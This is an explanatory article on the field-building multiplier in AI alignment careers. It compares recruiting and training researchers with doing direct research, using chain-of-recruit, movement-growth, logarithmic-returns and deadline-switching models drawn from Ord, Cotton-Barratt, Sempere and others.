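# Field-building multipliers versus direct research in early AI alignment careers

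## What the multiplier argument claims

AI alignment is the study of how to make advanced AI systems do what people intend. It belongs to the wider field of AI safety, which is young and still small. The career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours estimates in its guide *AI safety fieldbuilding* (2026) that a few dozen people worked full time on risks from advanced AI in 2017, and over a thousand in 2025.

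According to the multiplier argument, a new alignment researcher will usually do more good by spending a year finding and training someone else who could do alignment research than by spending it on a paper. On this view, the paper is one year's research, while the recruit may go on to do decades of it and bring in further recruits.

### Terms

Direct research is work that itself produces alignment results, such as an experiment, a proof or a new way of testing a model. Field-building means recruiting, training, mentoring and connecting people so that more or better alignment work happens later. Some writers call it capacity-building or movement-building.

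Much field-building takes place in courses, fellowships and student groups. Courses such as BlueDot Impact's teach newcomers the field's main problems and help them look for work in it. In mentored fellowships such as MATS, participants do research under an experienced researcher. University groups run reading groups and retreats, and direct keen students to programmes and employers.

The field-building multiplier is the research gained from a unit of time spent on field-building, divided by the research the same person would have produced directly in that time. If a researcher's year of field-building leads to five research-years of work at the standard she would have reached herself, the multiplier is 5. If the multiplier is below 1, she would have contributed more by doing research directly.

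"Gained" here refers only to impact beyond the counterfactual, which is what would have happened without the action. Asya Bergal's *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (2026) describes how Adam Kaufman joined a reading group at Harvard's AI safety student group, met the head of Redwood Research at a retreat, applied to MATS, spent the fellowship at Redwood and stayed on as a researcher. Kaufman called the student group "probably fairly counterfactual" for him. But the group, the retreat and MATS can't each be given full credit for his career, and some of it might have happened without any of them.

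80,000 Hours applies a discount for people who might have joined the field anyway. More than 7,000 people have taken part in BlueDot Impact's programmes, and close to 1,000 of them now work on AI safety full time. If the courses made each of those 1,000 only about 10% more likely to join the field, a team of seven would still have added nearly 100 careers. The 10% is an assumption, and the result is proportional to it, so at 1% the courses would account for about ten careers.

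### The simple form of the argument

Bergal works on the capacity-building team at Coefficient Giving, the funder formerly called Open Philanthropy. Her team gave away over $150 million in 2025. It has funded MATS, BlueDot Impact and 80,000 Hours, so she knows these programmes well and also has a stake in them.

She starts with what she calls the naive case, where a researcher can spend a little time either on direct work or on getting an equally talented friend into direct work for the rest of the friend's life. The friend adds a whole second career, so the researcher's lifetime impact almost doubles.

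If a researcher with 40 working years spends one of them bringing the friend into the field, she does 39 years of research and the friend does 40, for a total of 79 instead of 40. This nearly doubles her lifetime total, but the multiplier for the year itself is 40, because she gave up one research-year and gained 40. Both figures assume that the friend would not otherwise have entered the field, is as able as she is, and has 40 years in which the work remains useful. If her year raises the friend's chance of joining by only ten percentage points, the expected gain falls to 4 research-years. If the friend is also half as productive, it falls to 2.

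According to Bergal, the argument rests on assumptions about how good the researcher's own direct work would have been and how easily the researcher can persuade people of similar talent.

Bergal relies on judgement to assess the quality of the direct work and says she has no rigorous method of comparison. She thinks many marginal hires (people an employer only just decides to take on) at organisations such as Apollo Research, Redwood Research and METR could found or help to lead a field-building organisation, and would have more impact if they did. If the next candidate is nearly as good, the field loses little when a marginal hire goes elsewhere. However, 80,000 Hours reports that the gap between the best and second-best candidates for AI safety jobs is often large. This makes finding strong recruits more valuable, but it also makes a strong researcher's own direct work more valuable, so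 it does not settle which path has more impact.

Bergal asked two research leaders for comment, and both liked field-building but qualified her claim. Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood, did not know how many of those hires could do what she describes, but thought those who could should strongly consider it. He also found it very unclear whether MATS or Redwood is the better way to increase technical safety research. Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood's chief scientist, agreed that people do too little field-building, but wanted more of it to come from working researchers spending a larger fraction of their time on it.

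Bergal has more evidence for the premise about persuasion. Her team's surveys of people in or near the field, along with many individual accounts, convinced her that deliberate efforts often change careers. But the premise requires the recruit to be about as good as the recruiter, which is harder than changing careers in general. 80,000 Hours points out that the most capable people in an audience often have high standards and good alternatives, and a poor introduction may put them off more easily.

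### Ord's essay on timing

Matt Wage applied the same reasoning to altruists in general before Bergal's post, in *The haste consideration* (2012). He guessed that most people, if they were strategic, could in less than two years convince one equally effective person to devote themselves to improving the world. Somebody who did that and then stopped would have done as much good as somebody who idled for two years and then worked for a lifetime. Wage assumed that the convert would otherwise have done nothing altruistic, which sets the counterfactual share at 100%.

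The application to AI risk goes back to the philosopher Toby Ord. In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), he asked when an hour of work on reducing existential risk is worth most, and found both reasons to work earlier and reasons to work later.

Nearsightedness favours waiting, because distant threats are harder to understand and work done closer to them can be better directed. Ord imagines somebody who spends a decade on making self-improving AI safer, and then learns that another risk mattered more, that policy would have been the better approach, or that mainstream AI researchers were going to do the same work anyway.

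Other kinds of work also benefit from an early start. Course setting means working out whether an effort is heading in the right direction and changing direction if not, which is more useful the sooner it happens. Self-improvement covers lasting gains in ability that need little upkeep, such as a degree or a better-run organisation. Growth means using labour now to get more labour later. Serial depth is also a reason to start some research early. When each stage has to wait for the one before, as with the storeys of a skyscraper, adding people at the end cannot make up for lost years. Ord was least sure of this last factor, and the only business examples he knew of were on a scale of a couple of years.

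The multiplier argument came from Ord's discussion of growth. He expected a movement to grow exponentially, perhaps by double-digit percentages, until it had reached the people who were easiest to interest and began to level off. An hour of movement-building early on, he wrote, "could very well produce a hundred extra hours of labour" later. He also warned that fast growth might change a movement's values or make it more likely to collapse.

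Ord then estimated that, because of nearsightedness, specific research done immediately could plausibly have less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later. He estimated that labour spent on growth or on finding a better direction could plausibly produce ten times as much value. These are order-of-magnitude guesses with no model or data behind them, and Ord called for quantitative work on the question.

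The essay's advice depends heavily on when it was written. Ord cited a survey of 174 experts whose median estimate for an even chance of roughly human-level AI was 2040, or 2050 among a subgroup of leading researchers. He therefore assumed something like 25 to 35 years before most of the risk from AI, and recommended more course setting, self-improvement and growth "over the next decade", with research on specific risks taking a larger place in the decades after. That first decade ended in 2024, and Ord's *Broad Timelines* (2026) gives a median of 2038 for transformative AI.

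Ord's advice allowed for some early research, which is needed to learn whether a risk is credible, win academic respect and give a movement concrete work to point to. A reader who replied to the Global Priorities Project version of the essay argued that interesting research attracts people who want to do research, while talk about research attracts people who like to talk. Owen Cotton-Barratt, in *How valuable is movement growth*, likewise thought that in a promising area with no track record, direct work that demonstrates a credible approach may be among the most effective forms of movement-building. A paper can therefore have a field-building multiplier too, and a fair comparison has to count it as a benefit of direct research.

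### Logarithmic returns

A hundred later hours of research are worth a hundred times as much as one hour only if each hour achieves as much as the last. A common assumption in this literature is that returns are logarithmic, meaning that each doubling of total effort adds the same value, so each further unit of effort adds less.

The Global Priorities Project's *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* (2014) derives diminishing returns from uncertainty about how much work a problem needs. Suppose researchers know only that a problem will take between 100 and 102,400 research-years to solve. If they have no reason to favour any part of that range, each of its ten doublings has a 10% chance of containing the amount needed. Going from 100 to 200 research-years therefore raises the chance of a solution by ten percentage points. The next ten points take another 200 research-years, and the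 ten after that take 400. In general, the value of one more research-year is proportional to 1/z, where z is the total so far, so a year added to a total of 1,000 is worth a tenth as much as a year added to 100.

Cotton-Barratt extended the rule from single problems to whole fields. He drew on the philosopher Nicholas Rescher, who observed in 1978 that first-rate scientific discoveries arrive at a steady rate while the resources behind them grow exponentially, which is the pattern logarithmic returns predict. US drug approvals roughly follow the same pattern. The rule is less reliable at the beginning and end of a field's life. One study that Cotton-Barratt cites, which counted leading contributors, found that young fields fit a square-root rule better. If alignment is still that young, an extra research-year loses value more slowly. Once total research has grown tenfold, an extra year is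 worth about a third as much as before, compared with a tenth under the logarithmic rule.

Cotton-Barratt also used logarithmic returns to answer Ord. *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (2015) bases the value of extra work on the total that everyone will have done before the solution is needed. If AI comes early, that total will be small, so each research-year will be valuable, but only people already working on the problem can contribute. Recruits who need years of training will help mainly if AI comes late, when many others will also be working on the problem.

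He used estimates from a handful of colleagues to compare work aimed at AI that arrives within 20 years with work aimed at AI that arrives in 20 to 70 years. In a model where today's work has no effect on how much others do later, work aimed at early AI was about three times as valuable. In a model where 1% more work today leads to 1% more work at all later times, work aimed at late AI was about 50% more valuable. Individual estimates varied enough to reverse either result. Still, the ranking depended on whether today's work increases later work, which is the assumption that separates Ord's case for growth from a plain count of hours.

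### What the size of the multiplier depends on

The example of the friend with the 40-year career assumes fixed values for several things that vary in practice. One is the reproduction number, which is how many further researchers one researcher brings into the field over a career, on average. It determines whether a recruit starts a chain of recruitment or remains a single addition. Another is the time left before the deadline, the point after which new human researchers no longer matter. Ord was thinking in terms of decades. Bergal, asked about timelines under her post, replied that many people do useful work within a year of first getting involved.

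The multiplier also depends on the counterfactual share, the part of a recruit's career that would not have happened without the recruiter, and on the quality of the recruit's work compared with the recruiter's. Quality can be negative, since a recruit may speed up dangerous AI development or drive away potential allies.

The multiplier also depends on the state of the field. Mentor capacity, the number of newcomers experienced researchers can supervise well at one time, limits how many recruits become researchers. Field size matters because returns diminish as the field grows, and because a large field may have already recruited the people who were easiest to reach. Automated research labour, the alignment research that AI systems do with or without human direction, could make each recruit more productive or do the work that recruits would be trained to do.

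## How one recruit becomes many research-years

The larger claims for field-building depend on recruits bringing in further recruits. The simplest way to estimate the value of such a chain is to count its members.

### Chains of recruits

Suppose each researcher brings in R others over a career, where R is the reproduction number. One recruit leads to R more researchers, who lead to R² more between them, and then R³. If R is below 1, each generation is smaller than the last, and the total, including the original recruit, comes to

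1 + R + R² + R³ + … = 1/(1 − R)

At R = 0.5, one recruit leads to 2 researchers in all, and at R = 0.9, to 10. The total grows quickly as R nears 1. If a survey's estimate of R is 0.9, give or take 0.05, the true total could be anywhere from about 7 to 20.

The formula is standard in epidemiology. Arinaminpathy and McLean (2009), in *Evolution and emergence of novel human infections*, give it as the average size of an outbreak that starts from a single case. When R is above 1, an outbreak in their model can grow without limit, because the model leaves out the shrinking supply of people still to infect. A field with R above 1 would likewise grow until limited by something such as a shortage of interested people or jobs. Even when R is above 1, a chain that starts from a single case still dies out on its own with probability 1/R. At R = 2, a chain started by one recruit would die out half the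 time.

Chains vary widely around these averages. If researchers recruit at a steady rate and are equally likely to leave the field in any year, the chance that a recruit brings in nobody is 1/(1 + R). At R = 0.9 that is 53%, so more than half of all chains consist of one person, even though the average chain has ten people.

Academic family trees are similarly uneven. *Assessing Individual Intellectual Output in Scientific Research* traces three generations of students of humanities and behavioural science researchers in Mexico's national system of researchers. One senior reviewer had supervised 15 PhD graduates, eight of whom became members of the system, and the next two generations added 17 more members. Another had supervised seven graduates, one of whom became a member, with no further members in later generations. Many researchers in the study's random samples had no descendants in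 the system, though some may have had less time to produce any.

The value of R also depends on who counts as a recruit. In *Competition for engineering tenure-track faculty positions in the United States*, Roy, Velasco and Edwards (2024) divided the number of PhD graduates each year by the number of tenured and tenure-track professors, then multiplied by an average career of 20 years. For 2006 to 2021, this gave an average of 8.1 PhDs trained per professor over a career. But if the number of professorships stays constant, only one of those 8.1 can take over the professor's post and train more PhDs. R is therefore 8.1 if every graduate counts as a recruit, and 1 if only those who become professors count.

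An alignment programme can make the same mistake if it counts everyone who completes a course as a link in the chain. Only people who later recruit or train others extend the chain. Some graduates will never find a research post, and others will contribute decades of research without recruiting anyone.

Brian Tomasik's *The Haste Consideration, Revisited* reproduces a comment in which Ord rejected the idea that a chain of people who recruit recruiters is like a pyramid scheme, because nobody at the top collects a benefit from the people below. Ord agreed that a group whose members only recruit would not grow for long, and suggested that perhaps half of an organisation's time should go to the work itself. At that share, ten people in a chain would do as much research as five full-time researchers.

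### How quickly a chain grows

R counts the people someone brings into the field over a whole career, regardless of how quickly they do it. *Complexity of the Basic Reproduction Number (R0)* (Delamater, Street and colleagues, 2019) lists treating R0 as a rate over time among the common misunderstandings. Someone who brings in three people over 30 years has the same R as someone who brings in three over six. With five years left before the deadline, the slower recruiter can expect to bring in 0.5 people and the faster one 2.5.

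This distinction matters in the best-documented case of a research method spreading from person to person. In *The power of a good idea*, Bettencourt, Cintrón-Arias and colleagues (2005) studied how physicists in the United States, Japan and the Soviet Union took up Feynman diagrams, a way of organising particle calculations, after the Second World War. They went through the main physics journals page by page to count how many authors used the diagrams, then fitted several epidemic models to the counts.

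The simplest model gave an average R of about 7 for the United States, 17 for Japan and 6 for the Soviet Union. When the researchers added a learning period between first contact and first use, the American figure rose to 23 and the Japanese one to 105. The estimates depend so heavily on the model that they show little except that R was well above 1.

In every version, R was high because physicists could keep passing the method on for many years. Adoption was not especially fast. In the simplest model's best fit for the United States, a user passed the diagrams to about one new person every two years while most colleagues had yet to learn them, and kept doing so for about 22 years, which gives an R of 12. Over five years, the same user would have reached two or three people. The American data covered only six years, so most of the 22 years is extrapolated.

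The people who adopted the diagrams were also already physicists. Learning a new technique is a smaller step than moving into a new field, so an alignment researcher would probably have a lower R. If the deadline is near, much of the recruitment that R implies would not happen in time.

### Cotton-Barratt's model of movement growth

Counting the people in a chain of recruits leaves out how large the field would have become without that chain. Cotton-Barratt built his 2015 model of movement growth around that question.

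The model describes each person by awareness, which is how much they know about the movement, and inclination, which is how favourably they regard it or would regard it after learning more. The movement consists of people who are high in both. As it grows, more people hear about it, and some become more favourable or more hostile as they learn. Publicity mainly raises awareness, while advocacy reaches fewer people and mainly improves their inclination.

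Cotton-Barratt describes four states in which this growth can end. In saturation, the movement has enough people to do all the useful work, as when a fundraising campaign reaches its target. In collapse, opinion turns against the movement, or its supporters lose interest and stop bringing in new people. In controversy, as with abortion, almost everyone knows about the movement and a minority actively supports it, while many others do not. In acceptance, support becomes normal, as it did for taking lead out of consumer products.

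Under saturation and acceptance the movement has a natural final size, and extra recruiting only gets it there sooner. Cotton-Barratt works out the value of this by comparing two identical growth curves, one slightly ahead of the other. If the movement is one day ahead, its size on any given day is the size it would otherwise have had a day later. Adding up the difference over all days, the sizes in between cancel out, leaving one extra day at the final size in place of one day at the current size:

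Benefit = (eventual size − current size) × time by which growth is advanced

In his example, a movement of 10,000 people gains 10 members a day and will level off at 100,000. Ten extra members put it one day ahead. The benefit is 90,000 person-days of work, or about 250 person-years, so each of the ten recruits is worth about 25 years of direct work.

The result depends on the plateau, the size at which the movement stops growing. Each recruit is worth about 2.5 years if the movement stops at 20,000 and about 2,500 years if it reaches 10 million.

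A value of 25 years is less than the 40 years in Bergal's naive case because the recruit affects the movement's size only while it is still growing. Once the movement plateaus, it has the same number of members with or without the recruit.

Tomasik reached the same result with a simpler example, in reply to an 80,000 Hours essay in which Wage concluded that the next two years of an altruist's life might be worth more than all the years after them. Tomasik considered a quantity that grows from 1 to 2, 4, 7, 14, 24, 36 and 46, then stays at 50 for 15 periods. The total is 884. Starting one period further along raises it to 933, a gain of only 5.5%, although early growth looked like a return of almost 100% per period. The gain of 49 is the final size of 50 minus the starting size of 1, which matches Cotton-Barratt's formula.

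Tomasik also applied the exponential argument to the past. If a movement in 1975 was growing by 50% a year and its members reasoned as Wage did, they would have valued a year of their work as highly as 58 years of work done in 1985, or more than 190,000 years done in 2005. He found this hard to believe, except perhaps for a few founders.

### Cotton-Barratt's caveats

Nobody knows how large a young movement will become, and the largest possible sizes account for most of a recruit's average value. If a movement were equally likely to level off at 20,000 or 10 million people, a recruit would be worth about 1,250 research-years on average, nearly all of it from the 10 million case.

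The formula also applies only if recruiting moves the whole process forward, which includes increasing the number of people who have heard of the movement and are considering joining. Persuading ten people who are already close to joining to fill in a membership form uses up a pool of near-members without refilling it. Cotton-Barratt would discount the value of such recruits by up to a factor of ten. He adds that if the value of work depends on when people do it, or on how much others have already done, correcting for this will most likely favour direct work.

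When opinion on a movement is divided, recruiting can also lower the size at which it plateaus. Cotton-Barratt imagines a movement of 10,000 that is on course for a million members. A stunt brings in 300 people, equal to a month's growth, but permanently puts off 1% of those who might have joined. That 1% is 10,000 people at the plateau, though only 100 at the movement's current size. Over the first 20 years at full size, the stunt prevents more than twice as much work as it creates.

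Conversely, a small improvement in attitudes can add many potential members. If only people at least 3.8 standard deviations more favourable than average will join, a population of a billion contains about 72,000 potential members. Improving average attitudes by 0.1 standard deviations lowers that threshold to 3.7 and adds about 35,000 more.

He also applied the model to effective altruism, which he estimated had about 3,000 members and was growing by 10 a day. On average, he expected it to eventually do $10 billion of direct work a year. One new member would bring that forward by a tenth of a day, which is worth about $2.7 million. He reduced this to $700,000 because recruiting a member advances only part of the process, and then to $300,000 because later work may be worth less and some recruits would have done useful work anyway. He wrote that the inputs were "basically pulled out of my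 head", but that he would be mildly surprised to be wrong by much more than a factor of ten. In a 2017 foreword, he added that he had left out the costs of coordinating a large movement.

### One recruit compared with one research-year

A deadline changes the calculation because the field may still be growing when it arrives. Tomasik accepts that artificial general intelligence could be such a deadline, and that an earlier start would then matter much more. If his example ended after five periods, the total would be 28, or 51 with a one-period head start. That is an 82% gain, compared with 5.5% when the plateau lasts 15 periods.

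Cotton-Barratt's formula still works if the size of the field at the deadline takes the place of its eventual size. The following comparison is a worked illustration and not a published result. A field has 1,000 researchers and grows at a continuous rate of g = 0.25, or about 28% a year. It gains 250 people a year at first, so one extra recruit puts it 1/250 of a year ahead. After ten years it has about 12,180 people, which is 11,180 more than at the start. Dividing 11,180 by 250 gives 44.7 research-years. With T years left, the general formula is

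(e^(gT) − 1)/g

The current size of the field does not affect the comparison. If returns are linear, meaning that each research-year is worth as much as any other, one recruit is worth 44.7 research-years when ten years are left. The recruit does ten of those, and people recruited directly or indirectly through them do the other 34.7. When three years are left, one recruit is worth only 4.5 research-years, and the recruit does three of them.

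The ratio is calculated for a recruit who starts work immediately. If the recruit first trains for two years, neither producing research nor attracting anyone, the ratio drops from 44.7 to 25.6 with ten years left, and from 4.5 to 1.1 with three. The ratio must also be multiplied by the number of recruits that a year of field-building adds who would not have joined anyway. If a field-builder needs two years to win one recruit, and that recruit had an even chance of joining anyway, each year adds a quarter of a recruit, so the ratio is divided by four.

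Assuming linear returns also ignores what recruits choose to work on. *How the Haste Consideration turned out to be wrong*, written nine years after Wage's essay, lists as a disappointment that recruits often keep the priorities they learned when they joined. A reader replied that recruiting can still be the better choice. Suppose one year of recruiting produces two years of work, the recruiter later finds a cause ten times as important, and only a quarter of the recruits' effort moves to it. That half-year is worth five years on the original cause. The post's author accepted this reasoning but thought that recruits rarely change their views much, and that recruiting leaves less time for the thinking needed to find a better cause.

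### Two meanings of logarithmic returns

Assuming linear returns overstates the value of recruits, since most people in a recruit's chain work later, when many others are working too. Whether logarithmic returns correct for this depends on which quantity the logarithm applies to.

In one version, the value of each year's research is the logarithm of that year's effort, so a person's contribution depends on the proportion by which they increase it. In the field of 1,000, a new recruit adds 0.1%. After ten years the recruit's chain has grown to about 12 people and the field to 12,180, so the chain is still 0.1% of the field. Each year the chain is worth as much as one extra researcher is worth today. Over ten years it is worth ten research-years done now, whatever the growth rate, so the ratio is T.

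In the other version, value is the logarithm of all the research the field has accumulated by the deadline. An extra research-year adds the same amount to that total whether somebody does it in year one or year nine. Each research-year is less valuable if the field will have done a lot of research, but this reduces the value of the recruit's chain and of the direct research-year by the same factor, so their ratio returns to 44.7.

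| Years left | Logarithm of each year's effort | Linear, or logarithm of total research, g = 0.10 | Linear, or logarithm of total research, g = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 3.5 | 4.5 |
| 5 | 5 | 6.5 | 10.0 |
| 10 | 10 | 17.2 | 44.7 |

The versions suit different kinds of research. Safety tests of this year's AI models may be of little use once new models replace them. Each year then has its own most urgent tests, and an extra tester adds less in a year that already has many. This is equivalent to discounting research at the field's growth rate, so growth drops out of the ratio. The logarithm of total research suits a single hard problem that researchers must solve before the deadline, provided that early results remain useful. The Global Priorities Project derived logarithmic returns for a problem of this kind. Alignment includes both kinds of research, so even someone who is sure that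 returns are logarithmic, that g is 0.25 and that ten years remain could defend any ratio between 10 and 44.7.

With three years left, the choice of version hardly matters, since the ratio is 3 in one and 4.5 in the other. The gap grows with the time available, because the versions differ in how to value people who join late.

### Average and marginal growth

The figure of 44.7 also assumes that an extra recruit attracts others at the field's average rate. If a field of 1,000 gains 250 people in a year, that rate is a quarter of a person per member. But some of the 250 may have come because of news coverage, a new AI model or a job advertisement, and would have come even if the field had had 999 members.

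Cotton-Barratt notes, as one limit of his model, that adding a member today may have a much smaller long-term effect if growth comes mainly from outside, for example from political events or a related movement.

The formula can separate growth caused by existing members from growth caused by outside factors. Let r be the rate at which an additional researcher causes others to join, and g the growth rate of the whole field. The recruit's chain grows at r, so under linear returns its value is (e^(rT) − 1)/r. If existing members cause half of the field's growth of 0.25, r is 0.125 and the ratio over ten years falls from 44.7 to 19.9. If all the growth comes from outside, r is zero and the recruit adds only their own ten years. If returns are instead logarithmic in each year's effort, those ten years are worth less than ten years of work done now, because each researcher adds less as the field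 grows.

Feynman diagrams spread through both personal teaching and government funding. Bettencourt and colleagues found that almost everybody who adopted them had repeated contact with existing users first. But more than 80% of early adopters were graduate students or postdocs, and American physics was taking in students unusually fast after the war because the government was paying for it. That funding largely determined how many newcomers there were for existing users to teach.

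AI safety also seems to attract many people from outside the field. The Transformer article *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports that applications to MATS rose about twentyfold in three years as the idea of transformative AI became more mainstream. By 80,000 Hours' estimates, the number of people working full time on AI safety grew only about threefold in an average three-year period between 2017 and 2025. The gap suggests that public interest in AI produced many of the applications, although courses, student groups and former fellows must have encouraged some.

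Even when members cause the growth, new recruits may cause less of it than earlier ones did. *How the Haste Consideration turned out to be wrong* reports that its author's most successful recruits were a few close friends from school and from a local discussion group. His later attempts to persuade people had smaller effects, and he came to think that they did less good than his own direct work. If each person's closest friends are the easiest to recruit, a member's average success overstates what another year of recruiting would achieve. Two members of the same student group may also both know the one person who was likely to join, and only one of them can add that person to the field.

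Direct research also attracts people, which can remove much of the advantage of recruiting. *Knowledge epidemics and population dynamics models for describing idea diffusion* (2012) describes the Goffman-Newill model, in which scientists join a subfield after its papers "infect" them. Suppose researchers attract others at the average rate of 0.25 people a year simply by doing good research. A year of direct research then produces one research-year and a quarter of a recruit. With ten years left, a recruit is worth 44.7 research-years, so a quarter of one is worth 11.2 and the year of direct research is worth 12.2 in total. A recruit is then worth only 3.7 times as much as a year of direct research.

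The ratio of 44.7 is right only if people join because of deliberate field-building, which a researcher gives up by spending the year on a paper. The history of Feynman diagrams partly supports this view, since Bettencourt and colleagues knew of only one case in which physicists had learned the method well enough from publications alone. A paper may interest someone in a subject, but that person may still need a teacher. If the field has plenty of interested applicants and too few people to train them, a recruit who becomes a good mentor could help the field grow faster even when all the applicants come from outside.

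## When to stop growing the field and do the research

A field whose members only recruit produces no research, however fast it grows. Cotton-Barratt thought it obvious that movement-building cannot always be better than direct work, but harder to say how to compare the two. When to switch to research depends mainly on how many researchers a field-builder adds in a year and how much time is left.

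### With a known deadline

The simplest case is a worked example, not a published model. Suppose each full-time field-builder adds b researchers a year, recruits start work at once, every research-year is worth the same, and the deadline is exactly T years away.

Somebody who starts research t years before the deadline and continues until then produces t research-years. Somebody who instead spends a short time on field-building at that point adds people at a rate of b a year, each worth t research-years, and gives up research at a rate of one research-year a year. Field-building is therefore better while b × t is greater than 1. Everybody should build the field until 1/b years before the deadline, and then do research. At b = 0.5, the switch comes two years before the deadline.

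Take a field of 1,000 people with ten years left and b = 0.5. If everybody builds for eight years, the field grows to about 54,600 people, who produce about 109,000 research-years in the last two. If everybody does research from the start, the total is 10,000. The exact date of the switch matters less than the decision to build at all. Switching a year too early still gives about 99,000 research-years, and switching a year too late gives about 90,000.

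With three years left, the gain from field-building is small. One year of building followed by two of research produces about 3,300 research-years, compared with 3,000 if nobody builds. With two years left or fewer, building reduces the total.

A field of 1,000 people is very unlikely to reach 54,600 in eight years. As more people recruit, they compete for the same candidates, and newcomers start to outnumber the people who can train them. Both effects lower b, which moves the switch to research earlier. Two years may also be too short for research that has to proceed in stages, which was Ord's point about serial depth.

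Training moves the switch earlier too. If recruits need d years before they can contribute, someone recruited with t years left can do only t − d years of research, so the switch comes 1/b + d years before the deadline. At b = 0.5, a one-year delay moves it from two years to three. If trainees also cannot recruit anyone until they finish, the field's continuous growth rate before the switch falls from 50% a year to about 35%.

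b is easy to confuse with the field's growth rate. Suppose a field of 1,000 people, 100 of them full-time field-builders, gains 250 people a year. Its growth rate is 25%, but if the builders caused all of that growth, b is 2.5 and the switch comes less than five months before the deadline. If 200 of the 250 would have joined anyway, b is 0.5 and the switch comes two years before the deadline. Using the growth rate as b would wrongly put the switch four years before the deadline.

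Even 0.5 is an average over existing builders, and the next builder may add fewer people. At b = 0.25, the switch comes four years before the deadline, or six if recruits train for two years.

### With an unknown deadline

Nobody knows T. A constant hazard rate h is a simple way to represent this uncertainty. The average time left is then 1/h years, however long the field has already waited. Suppose also that the value of each year's research is the logarithm of that year's effort. In this second illustration, the field no longer switches all at once.

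Imagine that 1% of the field moves from research to field-building for a year. At b = 0.5, the field becomes 0.5% larger, and so does its research in every later year. If h is 0.1, ten years are left on average, so the gain comes to 5% of one year's research. The cost depends on how many people are doing research. If they make up 20% of the field, losing 1% of the field cuts that year's research by 5%, and the gain and the cost are equal. In general, the best share of direct research is

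h/b

as long as h is below b. At b = 0.5, this is 20% for a hazard rate of 0.1 and 60% for a hazard rate of 0.3. When h is equal to b or higher, everybody should do research.

The permanent split comes from the logarithmic returns, not the uncertain deadline. A year with no research is infinitely bad on a logarithmic scale, so some people must do research from the beginning. If the deadline is known, the best share of people doing research is 1/(b × years left). At b = 0.5, that is 20% with ten years left and 40% with five. It reaches 100% with two years left, when everybody does research in the linear version too. The same formula works for uncertain deadlines if the expected number of years left replaces the known number.

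Somebody starting a career needs to know what one more person would add, given how the field is already split. In this model, a year of field-building is worth (b/h) × s years of direct research, where s is the share of the field already doing research. With b = 0.5 and h = 0.1, this field-building multiplier is 4 if 80% of the field does research, 1 if 20% does, and 0.5 if 10% does. The same person should therefore do field-building in one field and research in another, depending on what share of each field already does research.

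Linear returns lead to a strange result when the deadline is uncertain. If a field of N people builds for S years and then does research until the deadline, its expected output is

N × e^((b − h)S)/h

When b is greater than h, the expected number of research-years grows with every year of delay. At b = 0.5 and h = 0.1, a field of 1,000 can expect 10,000 research-years if it starts research immediately, about 546,000 if it builds for ten years first, and almost 30 million if it builds for 20. With a 20-year delay, there is an 86% chance that the deadline arrives before anyone has done any research, but in the other 14% of cases the field is so large that the average is still higher. Because a later start always raises the expected total, a field that followed this calculation would keep building and never do any research.

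A plateau removes the paradox, because delaying research gains nothing once the field has stopped growing. Logarithmic returns also remove it, since they give much less weight to enormous fields in the distant future.

### Sempere's model of a growing movement

The closest published model to these illustrations concerns effective altruism in general, not AI alignment. *Labor, Capital, and the Optimal Growth of Social Movements* (Nuño Sempere, 2021) models a movement that has money and members. The movement can invest its money or spend it on direct work or recruiting. Its members can do direct work, recruit, or earn money for the movement. The aim is to maximise the value of direct work over all future time, discounted at a yearly rate δ.

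Two equations describe how the movement's capital K and its membership L change each year:

Change in K = r₁K − direct spending − recruitment spending + members' donated earnings

Change in L = r₂L + β × (recruitment spending^λ × recruiters^(1 − λ))^ε

Here r₁ is the return on capital, and r₂ is the rate at which membership would change without recruiting, which is usually negative because people leave or die. β measures how easy recruiting is, and λ measures how much recruiting relies on money rather than people. The full version also lets wages and the ease of recruiting change over time. If members' donated earnings are negative, the movement is hiring outsiders.

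The exponent ε (δ₂ in the paper) makes the model more realistic than one with a fixed b. In Sempere's example, ε is 0.44, so doubling both the money and the recruiters brings in only about 36% more people.

The project's later write-up, *A Model of Patient Spending and Movement Building* (2021), gives its main result for "patient" movements. A movement is patient if

δ < r − γη

where r is the return on capital, γ is the growth rate of labour productivity, and η measures how quickly the returns to direct work diminish (η = 1 gives logarithmic returns). The discount rate δ includes the yearly risk that a catastrophe, a loss of assets or a drift in values stops the movement from achieving its aims. Under some assumptions about diminishing returns to recruiting, a patient movement approaches a constant size, and so do the shares of its members who recruit and who do direct work.

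The movement's size stays constant once as many people leave each year as join. Sempere's tentative explanation is that, if wages and the ease of recruiting stay the same, a movement should spend more on recruiting until the return falls to what it could earn by investing. If recruiting returns 10% a year at first and capital returns 6%, the movement should keep adding recruiters and money until recruiting also returns about 6%. The spending needed to reach that point does not depend on the movement's wealth, so the same number of people join each year. But departures rise with membership. If 500 people join and 5% of members leave each year, growth stops at 10,000 members, when 500 also leave each year.

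The result changes if conditions keep improving. In Sempere's numerical example, where wages rise by 3% and recruiting becomes 1% easier each year, membership grows by about 3% a year indefinitely. Under a simple rule that always assigns half the members to recruiting and half to direct work, membership grows by 2.7% a year.

In the later write-up, spending on recruiting and spending on direct work both grow exponentially, but almost always at different rates, so one of them eventually takes nearly the whole budget. If recruiting is the better way to turn money into labour, the movement ends in a "Ponzi-esque" state where almost all its money goes to recruitment, though a constant share of members still does direct work.

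These long-run results fit AI alignment poorly. With a 6% return on capital, 2% productivity growth and logarithmic returns, a movement counts as patient only if δ is below 4%. Sempere's example sets δ at 0.5%, but a 10% yearly chance of reaching the deadline would by itself push δ above 4%. *A Model of Patient Spending and Movement Building* also acknowledges that it leaves out movements that can lower δ by reducing existential risk in the near term. Alignment research aims to do this, so early direct work has a benefit that the model does not count.

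The short run is more relevant. Sempere finds that when recruiting is cheap, a small movement may be unable to afford the ideal amount. If it can't borrow, it should spend nearly all its money on recruiting until the returns fall. This resembles the build-first phase of the simple switching rule. However, the paper is an unfinished draft, and its parameter values are only examples.

### Investing or crunching

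A model designed for AI risk has to include a date after which the work no longer helps. In *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (2022), Tristan Cook and Guillaume Corlouer built one around the uncertain arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI). In their main version, a single funder divides money between safety research and influence over AI developers. They concluded that funders should spend at least 5% of their capital each year, and up to 35% in some cases; actual spending at the time was at most 3%.

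Their alternate version is closer to the choice between field-building and research. In it, a community has a stock of capacity, including people, skills, trust and some kinds of knowledge, that grows when left alone. The community can also "crunch", using up capacity to produce work that helps immediately but soon goes out of date. Examples include applying safety ideas to current AI systems and asking AI developers or policymakers for favours.

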